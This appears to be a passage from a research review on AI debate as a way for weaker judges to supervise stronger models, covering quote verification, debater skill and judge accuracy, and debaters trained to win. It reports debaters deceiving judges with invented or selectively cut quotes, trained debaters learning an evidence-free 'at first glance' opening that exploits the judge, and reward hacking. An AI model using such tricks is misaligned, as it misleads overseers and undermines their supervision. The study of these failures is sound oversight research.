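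The human results show no clear benefit from making a GPT-4-level debater more persuasive to people. In the team's first experiment, in November 2023, the debaters were an earlier version of GPT-4 that wrote a single draft with no critic, and people judged those debates with an accuracy of at least 86%. The final trial used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, the most optimised debater the team had, and accuracy was 88%. The comparison is rough because the questions and instructions differed, and accuracy that high leaves little room to improve.

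That first experiment also complicates the comparison between students and GPT-4. It used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where judges of the model's debates were only 78% accurate. Since the model was the same, the higher accuracy must have come from differences in the instructions, format, questions or judges. Such differences can evidently matter as much as the debaters' skill.

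### A dispute over the abstract

When the team announced its paper online in 2024, one reader objected that the abstract overstated the result. The abstract reported that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, without specifying what kind. The reader wanted it to name the dataset and make clear that the debaters knew more than the judges but were otherwise similar to them.

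The reader objected that reading a hidden story is a narrow task, and that debate may work differently when a model also reasons better than its supervisor, rather than only having read more. The reader also believed that debate had failed on other tasks. If so, the experiment showed that debate can work on a favourable task, which is a weaker finding than success on a task chosen in advance.

The authors largely agreed. They said they had been trying to keep the abstract short and would add the qualification. The published abstract limits the finding to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and describes the judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. The authors also confirmed that they had tried other tasks first. In the appendix of Khan and colleagues, debate without hidden information lowered accuracy on nine of ten benchmarks when the same model argued and judged. The authors didn't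 consider this strong evidence against debate, since they had spent only a few weeks on it and hadn't trained any debaters. They also said they had tested the link between skill and accuracy only on QuALITY and hoped someone would try it elsewhere.

Another reader complained about the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Someone working on AI policy might read only the title and conclude that persuasive models are good for the truth in general. Changing "leads" to "led" would have fixed this. The first reader thought the title met the field's usual standards, and the authors kept it.

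The criticism of the abstract was justified, and the reply about earlier failures strengthens it. The team chose hidden stories after finding that debate worked there and not elsewhere. This doesn't cast doubt on the accuracy figures or the trend, but we can't use them to estimate how often new tasks would show the same result.

### Have newer models repeated the result?

The tournament ran in December 2023, with a preview version of GPT-4-Turbo as its strongest debater. Within the following year, two teams found a similar trend on *QuALITY*, Kenton and colleagues by comparing different models and Arnesen and colleagues by training a small model to debate. Neither team tested debaters much stronger than GPT-4-Turbo.

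The closest later work is *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, from October 2025. It also uses hidden stories, but it studies how debate strategies evolve and how well they carry over to new questions, rather than repeating the tournament with stronger models.

Newer studies of debate mostly don't use hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 on which they already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. This supports debate as a format when judges start with their own views, which they couldn't have about the science-fiction stories. It doesn't show whether more skilled debaters would have helped further.

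Carro and colleagues varied the judges, from small open models to GPT-5.2 and people, but used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater throughout. Their results can show how a judge's ability affects the verdict, but not whether the truthful side wins more often as the debaters improve.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* compares several debaters, including o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gives each debater two ratings, one for arguing in line with its beliefs and one for arguing against them, much as Khan's team did for correct and incorrect answers. The gap between the two ratings did not track overall persuasiveness. This is a reason not to assume that the earlier trend carries over to newer models, but it doesn't refute that trend, because beliefs aren't the same as correct answers and these debates had no hidden story.

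## How much depends on quotes the judge can trust?

The judge's accuracy in these debates depends heavily on quotes. It is harder to tell whether the widening advantage also depends on them, because Khan and colleagues gave all 20 debaters in their tournament the same way to prove that a quote was real.

### How the software checks a quote

A debater puts tags around each passage it quotes. Software strips the punctuation from the passage and the story, converts both to lower case, and searches the story for an exact match. It labels the passage verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. Quotations without tags get no label and count as unverified. People judging the debates saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotes.

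The debaters also see the labels from the next round on, so each can point out that the other has invented a quotation. With best-of-N, the software labels every draft before the scoring model rates it, so a draft with a false quotation is less likely to reach the judge, provided the label lowers its score.

Model judges sometimes believed quotes that were marked unverified. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing only the labels in the transcripts. Under their first instructions, the judge was about equally accurate whichever debater's quotes were marked unverified. After they explained the verification system more explicitly and added advice for the judge to follow while thinking, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the correct debater's were. Relying on the labels protects the judge from invented quotes, but it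 also means that a truthful debater can lose for getting one word of a quotation wrong.

Later models are still vulnerable to invented evidence. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single well-crafted piece of invented evidence raised GPT-5's belief score to 85.4%.

### Taking away the quotes or the arguments

To find out how much the quotes mattered, Khan and colleagues ran three kinds of debate: one where debaters could only quote, one where they could only argue in their own words, and the usual kind, where they could do both. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 argued both sides, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

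The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, well ahead of the usual mix of quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy. Free argument therefore helped the untruthful side more than the truthful side. This makes sense because a misleading quote needs more explanation than one that settles the question. The team kept the arguments in its main experiments because they make debates easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models. Its model judge's 76% accuracy therefore comes from a less accurate format than quotes alone.

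The quotes-only debates resemble the handwritten-digit game from the original proposal. A pixel is genuine by construction, and so is a verified quote.

The human judges seem to have relied on the quotes too. Sixteen of the 21 answered a survey partway through the study, and 81% of those 16 said they mostly used quotes to decide. But the three-way comparison used only a model judge, so it doesn't show how far people's accuracy would fall without quotes.

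It also used only one debater, a strong one, so it shows that quotes raise accuracy at that level of skill, but not whether the truthful side's advantage would still widen as debaters grow stronger if the quotes were removed. Testing that would require rerunning the whole tournament without the labels, and the result is hard to predict. Stronger debaters might invent more convincing plots, which would help the untruthful side. They might also get better at catching contradictions in an invented plot, and then the truthful side's advantage could still widen from a lower starting point.

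Consultants, who argue without an opponent, had the same quote tool as debaters, yet the judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Verified quotes alone are therefore not enough to ensure that greater persuasiveness helps the judge find the truth. An opponent is also needed, but no one has tested whether an opponent would be enough without verified quotes.

### Why an unverified story is hard to refute

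Khan and colleagues doubt that debate would be effective without verified quotes. They argue that a debater with the incorrect answer could make up a different story in which that answer is correct, and a judge who can't read the real story would have no way to find out.

A refutation only works if the judge can recognise it as one. Suppose a debater invents a scene in which the captain confesses to sabotage, and its opponent replies that the story contains no such scene. The judge has two confident accounts of a text it can't see. It can look for contradictions within each account, but a careful liar can avoid those and invent more details to answer every objection. With the quote tool, the opponent can challenge the liar to quote the confession, and the liar will have either no quote or one labelled as unverified.

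When the judge can't see the story, this weakens the original argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a fact the judge can't confirm does little to constrain the liar.

### Do better debaters quote better?

Khan and colleagues counted the quotes that some of their debaters used in self-play. GPT-4-Turbo quoted mostly genuine passages, which the team thought was probably one reason for its high rating. Best-of-N and critiques both increased the number of verified quotes, regardless of the base model. Stronger debaters also chose longer passages. Claude 2.1 used the most quotes, but they were shorter.

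Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and invented more. The team counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no overlap with the story by its measure of similarity. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. (Arnesen and colleagues also saw quoting increase as they trained a debater to win.)

This suggests one way that greater skill could favour the truthful side. A judge that discounts unverified quotes pushes debaters towards real ones, and the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one. The truthful side can therefore gain more as debaters learn to use more of the story.

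But some of the improvement is only in handling the format. A weak debater may copy a sentence slightly wrong or forget the tags, and the judge will discount good evidence. Correcting such mistakes would raise a debater's rating, and probably help the truthful side more, without making the debater any better at reading or reasoning. This gain is also limited, because GPT-4-Turbo already quoted mostly genuine passages, so further progress has to come from choosing better ones.

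### What a genuine quote can hide

An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. Khan and colleagues print a draft argument about a narrator who suspects that a job-seeker called Gorb is an Earthman posing as an alien. The draft quotes the narrator's reaction: "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." If the other debater had to argue that the narrator admires Gorb, it could quote only "I could appreciate his cleverness". The software would label the quote as verified, and the judge would see what looks like proof of admiration. The opponent could correct this impression by quoting "I wasn't buying it" from the same sentence.

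Other tricks pass the check just as easily.

| What the debater does | Label | How the opponent can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a line | Unverified | Point to the label |
| Cuts a sentence short | Verified | Quote the rest of it |
| Quotes a character who is lying | Verified | Quote the passage that reveals the lie |
| Leaves out the decisive passage | None | Quote that passage |
| Falsely claims that something never happens | None | Quote the place where it happens |

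All but the first of these remedies require an opponent who finds the right passage, which helps explain why judges did so much worse in consultancy with the same tool. In 74% of the consultancies where people reached the wrong verdict, they did so because they couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the incorrect answer. They could ask for evidence against the consultant's answer, but if none came, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly attributes many of the judges' mistakes in the earlier study with human consultants to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

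This kind of selection also misleads newer models. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that twelve of fourteen models accepted unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time when shown true fragments in misleading arrangements. A judge model reviewing the evidence often failed to correct them.

Quotes help the truthful side most when the story states the answer outright. Some true answers have no quote to support them, so even a good opponent can't always help. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. True claims that something never happens are also hard to support with quotes. If the narrator never praises Gorb, no single passage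 proves it, but the other side can quote part of a sentence that seems to disprove it.

### What could replace quotes in other subjects?

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect the form of that evidence to vary by subject, suggesting simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Kenton and colleagues are more critical of the existing evidence and call a judge who sees only short verified quotes "artificially" limited. In their own experiments, debate clearly beat the unaided judge only when the debaters could quote an article the judge couldn't see. But the judge also started with less information on those tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the quotes caused the improvement.

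For computer programs, the closest equivalent to a trusted quote is running the code. If a debater claims that a program crashes when given an empty list, the judge can run it on one. A single failing test proves the program wrong, which few quotes can do for an answer about a story. Passing tests prove less, because a debater can pick inputs that work, just as it can pick convenient passages. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined a related problem without debate, in which a weak reviewer checks a stronger coding agent's work for omissions. The study kept the reviewer the same and changed its evidence. Organising the evidence was not enough to make decisions reliable. The evidence also had to be backed by running the code or by another independent check.

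When the judge can see the whole problem, speeches may add little to what it can check for itself. Elasky and Nakasako tested this with programming problems and with puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, by showing the judge only the proposed answers, without any speeches. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition, so the judge could do without the debaters' arguments, as it could in the quotes-only debates.

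*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post, reports better results for several pairs of newer models. It suggests that debate helped when judges treated a criticism as a reason to check the answer, rather than as testimony from an authority. In the pairs where debate failed, according to the post, judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. In debates about a hidden story, software checks the quotes, but here the judge has to do the checking, and a weak judge may not be able to.

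An obvious remedy is to give such a judge a calculator or a way to run code. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), a version of the benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, instead gave some debaters a calculator in debates about 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had only basic instructions. A calculator makes a debater's sums more reliable, but the judge benefits fully only if it can tell a calculated result from an invented one. For harder mathematics, a proof checker could settle whether a disputed step follows from the previous ones. If it could check the entire proof, though, the debaters would have little left to argue about except whether the proof answers the right question.

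Factual disputes need sources. Debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had to give a web address with each piece of evidence they highlighted, and the judging criteria included deductions for misrepresenting evidence. The judge can use the address to find the source, but someone still has to read the page and decide whether to believe it.

*Debating Truth* (2025) gave two debaters evidence about real-world claims and had a third model decide between them. This method beat single models and other multi-model methods, which the paper attributes to the models misreading evidence, overlooking evidence and speculating less often. A string match can't detect any of those errors, so the result gives some reason to think that an opponent is useful outside fiction too. But a dishonest debater would try to pollute the evidence heavily, and the paper leaves that condition to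 future work.

The amount of evidence also matters. The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiments were about 8,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so both debaters could read everything. The experiments don't show whether debate would work as well with a larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question. With thousands of papers to choose from, a debater could find genuine support for many false claims, and its opponent might not be able to cite the paper that rebuts them. Strong models also learn things in training that they can't trace to any source, and a truthful debater relying on them would have nothing to quote.

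## Does the advantage widen in mathematics, science, logic and code?

When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, the truthful side still tends to win, but the evidence that its advantage grows with the debaters' skill is limited and mixed. Two experiments found no clear trend. Two others found that the advantage grew, though one found this only after training the judge. The newest results, on code, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, come from a format that doesn't assign sides to the debaters.

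### Nine tasks, four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read: a *QuALITY* story, a Wikipedia passage, or an expert's explanation of a graduate-level science question. Five tasks had no hidden text and used the same science questions without the explanation, exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, logic puzzles, and questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. The ninth used college-level questions about images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

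Every question had two answers. For most multiple-choice questions, the team picked the wrong answer at random, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most tempting one. In the logic puzzles, both answers were chains of reasoning, and the team made the wrong chain by swapping "is" and "is not" in the right one.

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated over three rounds, using best-of-4 sampling. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The judge working alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat.

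| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, hidden text | Debate compared with judge alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The second and third rows matter most for supervision, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Only one of the two judges in those rows clearly benefited from debate, and the benefit was small. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and debate made no significant difference there.

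Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers have trained these judges to answer questions rather than weigh debates. This fits one of their side experiments, in which telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then followed its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

### The ratings

The rating study used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each wrote only an opening argument, so there were no rebuttals. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings of different debaters.

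All five debaters did better when arguing for correct answers. On tasks with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with a debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy also rose. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judge accuracy hardly varied from one debater to another, and the advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the result from *QuALITY* may not carry over robustly to other tasks.

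Best-of-4 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. The team called this a mildly negative sign for training debaters, because best-of-N approximates training with less compute, and both select for whatever persuades the judge.

The flat result on the open tasks is weaker evidence against debate than it looks, because a modest trend could easily have gone undetected in so few debates. Five debaters make ten pairs, so 512 debates come to about 51 per pair, compared with 582 in each match of Khan's tournament. With 51 debates, chance typically moves a win rate near 50% by seven percentage points, and by more when the debates are split by type of task.

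The choice of judge is also a problem. None of the five debaters in the main rating study was a stronger model than the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so on the open tasks they had no reasoning advantage over it. A repeat with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge gave broadly similar results, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better. This eases the concern about the judge, but the small number of debates remains a problem.

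### Why a hidden text makes the trend easier to see

The debaters' skill has a large effect on the verdict when the judge can't read the story, because the judge then depends on them for nearly everything. Their skill matters less when the judge can work on the question itself. Kenton and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the difference between their tasks.

Suppose the judge settles 70% of questions from its own knowledge, whatever the debaters write. On the other 30%, a strong debater beats a weak one 80% of the time. The strong debater argues for each answer equally often, so it wins only half of the questions the judge settles from its own knowledge. Its overall win rate is therefore 59%, which shrinks the rating gap on the 400-point scale from about 240 points to about 60.

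The gain in accuracy shrinks in the same way. If better debaters raise the truthful side's win rate from 60% to 80% on the unsettled questions, overall accuracy rises by six percentage points instead of 20. The values on both axes of the plot cover a narrower range, while the random error stays the same size. The truthful side may still start with a large advantage, because the judge is often right without help. Kenton and colleagues found that arguing for the truth was easier, especially on the open tasks, yet the debaters differed less on those tasks.

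On this account, skill still favours the truth, but the judge's own knowledge hides the effect. Another explanation is that the judge can't make use of better arguments. The team read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error. The truthful debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge had failed to act on it.

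More skill would have helped the truthful debater in the debates about hidden stories, where it had usually chosen poor quotes. In the logic puzzles, it had often already made the necessary point, so more skill would have added little unless it made that point easier to follow.

If the judge's knowledge is hiding the trend, the trend should reappear on questions where the judge is unsure before the debate. If the judge can't follow the arguments, the trend should stay flat on those questions too. Kenton and colleagues report ratings by type of task, not by how sure the judge was beforehand, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

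### School mathematics, twice

*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, 2024) repeated the rating study on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a generated wrong answer and a worked solution leading to it. Seven debaters, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each faced all the others in single-turn debates. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o served as judges.

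More persuasive debaters did not produce more accurate verdicts. Debate beat consultancy only slightly, and it didn't consistently beat the judge working alone.

The skill ratings may partly reflect how much a debater writes like its judge. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also competing. The Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B. The two GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but the two Llama judges did not. If the ratings do reflect this similarity, they are a poor measure of skill and would make a real link between skill and accuracy hard to find.

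Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, including Panickssery, used the same kind of problem in 2025 and found the opposite, that the truthful side's advantage rose with the debater's capability in all four versions of debate they tried. Their debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. They presented the finding as a reproduction of the result from Khan and colleagues.

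One difference is that the team chose debaters stronger than the judge, whereas Panickssery's tournament included several weak debaters. The judge was also good at these problems. On average, it gave the correct answer a probability of about 81% by itself and about 85% after a simultaneous debate (calculated from the published scores, assuming copies of one model debated each other).

The rise is less informative than it sounds because the team calculated capability and advantage from the same judge probabilities. A debater's capability is its average score for persuading the judge. Suppose two models each debate their own copies, and the judge picks the right answer on 80% of questions in both cases. The judge is 70% confident after the first model's debates and 90% confident after the second's. The second model gets a higher capability score and twice the advantage, although the truthful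 side wins equally often. The study is also small, with five debaters and one judge, and the team called it demonstrative.

### Training the judge

If ordinary training leaves models poor at judging debates, training them to judge might help. George and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each, in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong answer for the untruthful side to defend.

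The team fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, it fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. This is a demanding baseline because the blind judge can also learn from the 500 labelled questions. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

| What the judge reads | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
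| Question and answers only | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate between copies of the judge's base model | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The same, with best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.75% |

Both columns rise from top to bottom. Debates between copies of GPT-3.5 barely improved the GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy, but it rose four points with GPT-4o debaters and six with best-of-4. George and colleagues also found that this judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. This is the best evidence that debaters' skill can help the truthful side when nothing is hidden from the judge.

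A reader objected that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates and might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Weaker debaters would then seem to produce less accurate verdicts because their debates looked less like the training data. A member of the team replied that the ratings were about the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge for each debater would give roughly the same graph. The second and third rows of the table also support this reply, since the judge in the second row had been trained to judge debates by its own base model.

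Best-of-4 did not significantly raise GPT-4o's rating, though it should have if best-of-4 makes a debater more persuasive and the rating measures persuasiveness. The two rows for GPT-4o therefore give little support for a link between rating and accuracy.

The judge needed training, because no debater could bring an untrained GPT-3.5 judge up to the blind judge's accuracy. Training the judge on debates by models of mixed skill also failed, and the team presumed that it had learned to ignore the debates. A judge seems to rely on debaters only if doing so has consistently helped. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on the study of student debaters, called these results "very preliminary".

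Training a judge this way also requires 500 questions with known answers. Supervisors could take them from easier material, but the judge's habits might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. George and colleagues didn't test for this, because their new questions came from the same set.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used newer models and harder problems in their proposer-critic debates. The critic was a second copy of the proposer and was free to agree with it. Both argued for two rounds before a weaker judge. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer in both setups.

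The team used 976 competitive-programming problems, whose solutions are checked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The scores below are macro-F1, which equally weights the judge's performance on "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Consultancy | Debate |
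|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate helped the first three pairings, which are the most capable, by 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. The first pairing's gain fell to seven points when the judge got simpler instructions, and the team considers this lower figure more reliable. Debate had no detectable effect on the last two pairings, where the samples were large enough to rule out an improvement of more than three to five points.

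Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by seven to ten percentage points, while the share of right answers that it rejected barely changed. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because on the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer made no significant difference to one judge and made the other worse.

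Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings. When the team removed every speech after the critic's opening, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton and colleagues had similarly found no effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. These results fit poorly with the original proposal, which expects the truth to emerge as each side answers the other. But a critic that has just read a flawed program can name the flaw immediately, so debates on these tasks may not need rebuttals.

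### The condition for success

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is with the answer alone. It also requires the judge to check the critic's claims before accepting them.

A debater that is better at checking answers than at solving problems does not always help the judge. All the debater models could recognise a correct answer more often than they could produce one, including those in the two failed pairings. But in those pairings the judge was already about as good as the critic at recognising correct answers, so the critic could not help.

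The team reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings showed these signs in at least 91% of the sampled full debates. The gpt-oss-20B judge showed them in 82% of sampled consultancies but only 31% of sampled debates.

With only five pairings, the condition is still a hypothesis, as the team says. Both parts held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show whether either part would be enough alone.

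The second part is also open to doubt. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which could mean that the judge checked the critic's work carefully or simply agreed with it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same team, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on the hardest problems, which explains some of the fall, but the team concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

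The post also includes three pairings on competition mathematics. Debate scored higher than consultancy for the stronger Qwen pair (0.69 against 0.54) and for gpt-oss (0.75 against 0.68), but did not significantly improve accuracy for the weaker Qwen pair. The results are less impressive compared with a judge that sees only the proposed answer, since the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 that way too. The proposer's defense of its answer lowered this judge's accuracy to 0.68, and adding the critic only restored it to 0.75.

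### What this says about skill

These results are only indirect evidence of whether skill favours the truthful side, because no model has to defend a wrong answer. The critic gives its actual assessment, and the proposer defends its own answer. A reader of the post who had worked on earlier debate studies said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the team accepted that it isn't adversarial.

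The same reader worried that macro-F1 rewards a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even when it is guessing. The team responded by reporting plain accuracy, which debate raised by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings, by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on code, and by 2.5 and 5 points in the two successful mathematics pairings. The benefit is therefore real, though sometimes much smaller than the gain in macro-F1.

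The most capable pairings gained most, but this doesn't establish that the advantage grows with debater skill. The stronger Qwen pairing has both a better debater and a better judge than the weaker one, and no comparison changes the debater while keeping the judge fixed.

The team did do the reverse, keeping the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replacing the 35B judge with a second copy of the 122B model. The score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about three. This fits the arithmetic about judges that know more, because a judge that can assess the answer itself has less use for the critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which trained models on mathematics, similarly found that an extra turn for rebuttals helped a weakened judge but not the standard one.

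The steady score for debate also suggests that the critic, not the judge, limited the score. If so, a better critic should lead to better verdicts, at least when it has no incentive to mislead.

### When the answer key is wrong

When debates aren't about stories, experimenters also have trouble establishing which side is truthful. Kenton and colleagues reviewed debates about popular falsehoods and found that six of the judge's 12 mistakes involved ambiguous questions, which the untruthful debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

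Code has the same problem even though it is marked automatically by tests. In an earlier experiment on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako's judge accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced this to faulty tests and instructions. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. A series from 1 to 10 January should have ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters' programs produced ten, so they failed the test even though the judge accepted them. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

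In mathematics, a final answer can be right even when the reasoning isn't. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the correct number using a step it hadn't proved, and the critic didn't challenge it. Grading only the final answer would count that as a success. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their paper for this reason. For the later post, they corrected the labels in one set of problems and dropped another set whose labels were too unreliable.

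Wrong labels make a trend look flatter as well as lowering measured accuracy. If better debaters raised the truthful side's real win rate from 60% to 80%, but the answer key was wrong on a tenth of the questions, the measured rate would rise only from 58% to 74%. This is because convincing the judge of the truth on a mislabelled question is scored as a win for the wrong side. Khan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Hard programming or mathematics problems may have no comparable group of people who can check the answers.

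## Does training debaters to win help the truth?

Training debaters to win has helped the truth slightly, but it has also taught some models to fool the judge. Two experiments trained debaters to argue about stories the judge could not see. In one, training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, and the other found no clear change. Newer experiments on mathematics and code mostly measure instead whether a model's own answers become more accurate when a critic attacks them. So far, the answers have improved, even where the critic learned to bluff.

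### Why is training a harder test than best-of-N?

Best-of-N can only pick from what a model already writes. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge. With 16 drafts per argument, the trick turns up in about 1.6% of arguments, and the debater is no more likely to use it next time. Training makes the model more likely to write whatever won, so each win makes the trick more common, until it may appear in almost every argument. Training also reinforces good evidence that wins, but the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so it doesn't distinguish that evidence from the trick.

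Tricks that please a judge may also carry over to new questions more easily than real ability does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained one model on mathematics problems graded with an answer key and another on problems graded by a model judge, then repeated both runs with a fifth of the problems. With fewer problems, the first model's gains carried over much less well to new problems, while the second model lost far less of its ability to please the judge. The team attributes this to a judge having much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

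Researchers disagree about how closely best-of-N matches training. In an online discussion of persuasive debaters, one commenter called it "a really good approximation" of training. Another accepted it as a stand-in for moderate amounts of training, but expected real training to optimize debaters much more strongly.

### The first trained debaters

Anthropic (2023) trained Claude 2 on two-answer questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Two copies of the model each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and software marked which quotes were genuine. The judge gave each answer a score. Training rewarded the winning argument by the gap between the scores and penalised the losing one by the same amount. The team also trained the judge on the correct answers while training the debaters.

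On 500 new questions, later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, and best-of-N made them stronger. But when each version debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debater's rating.

Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during the experiment because the judge improved. These figures come from comparing the judge at three stages of its own training, each averaged over all the debaters. A second judge, trained on the same questions without reading any arguments, stayed at about 67%.

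The flat result is weaker evidence against debate than it seems, because the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. With 500 questions, chance typically moves accuracy by about two points. Anthropic suspected the models of the time were too limited to show the effect.

Training debaters to win can teach them to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In an early version of the experiment, before the team began training the judge, debaters with the incorrect answer learned to open by saying that the other answer might look right "at first glance" but that a closer look supported theirs. This stock opening contains no evidence, but it swayed the judge. The problem went away once the team trained the judge too, but this requires questions with known answers.

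### Training a small model on its own debates

Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, most by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling and the rest by people. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time. Fine-tuning also made the judge's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely, which mattered because that confidence served as the debater's reward. The researchers then kept the judge fixed while training the debater.

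During self-play, one debater wrote two versions of its opening and two versions of its second speech for each opening, so the judge read four complete debates. Each second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's side. Each opening's score was the average over the two debates that began with it.

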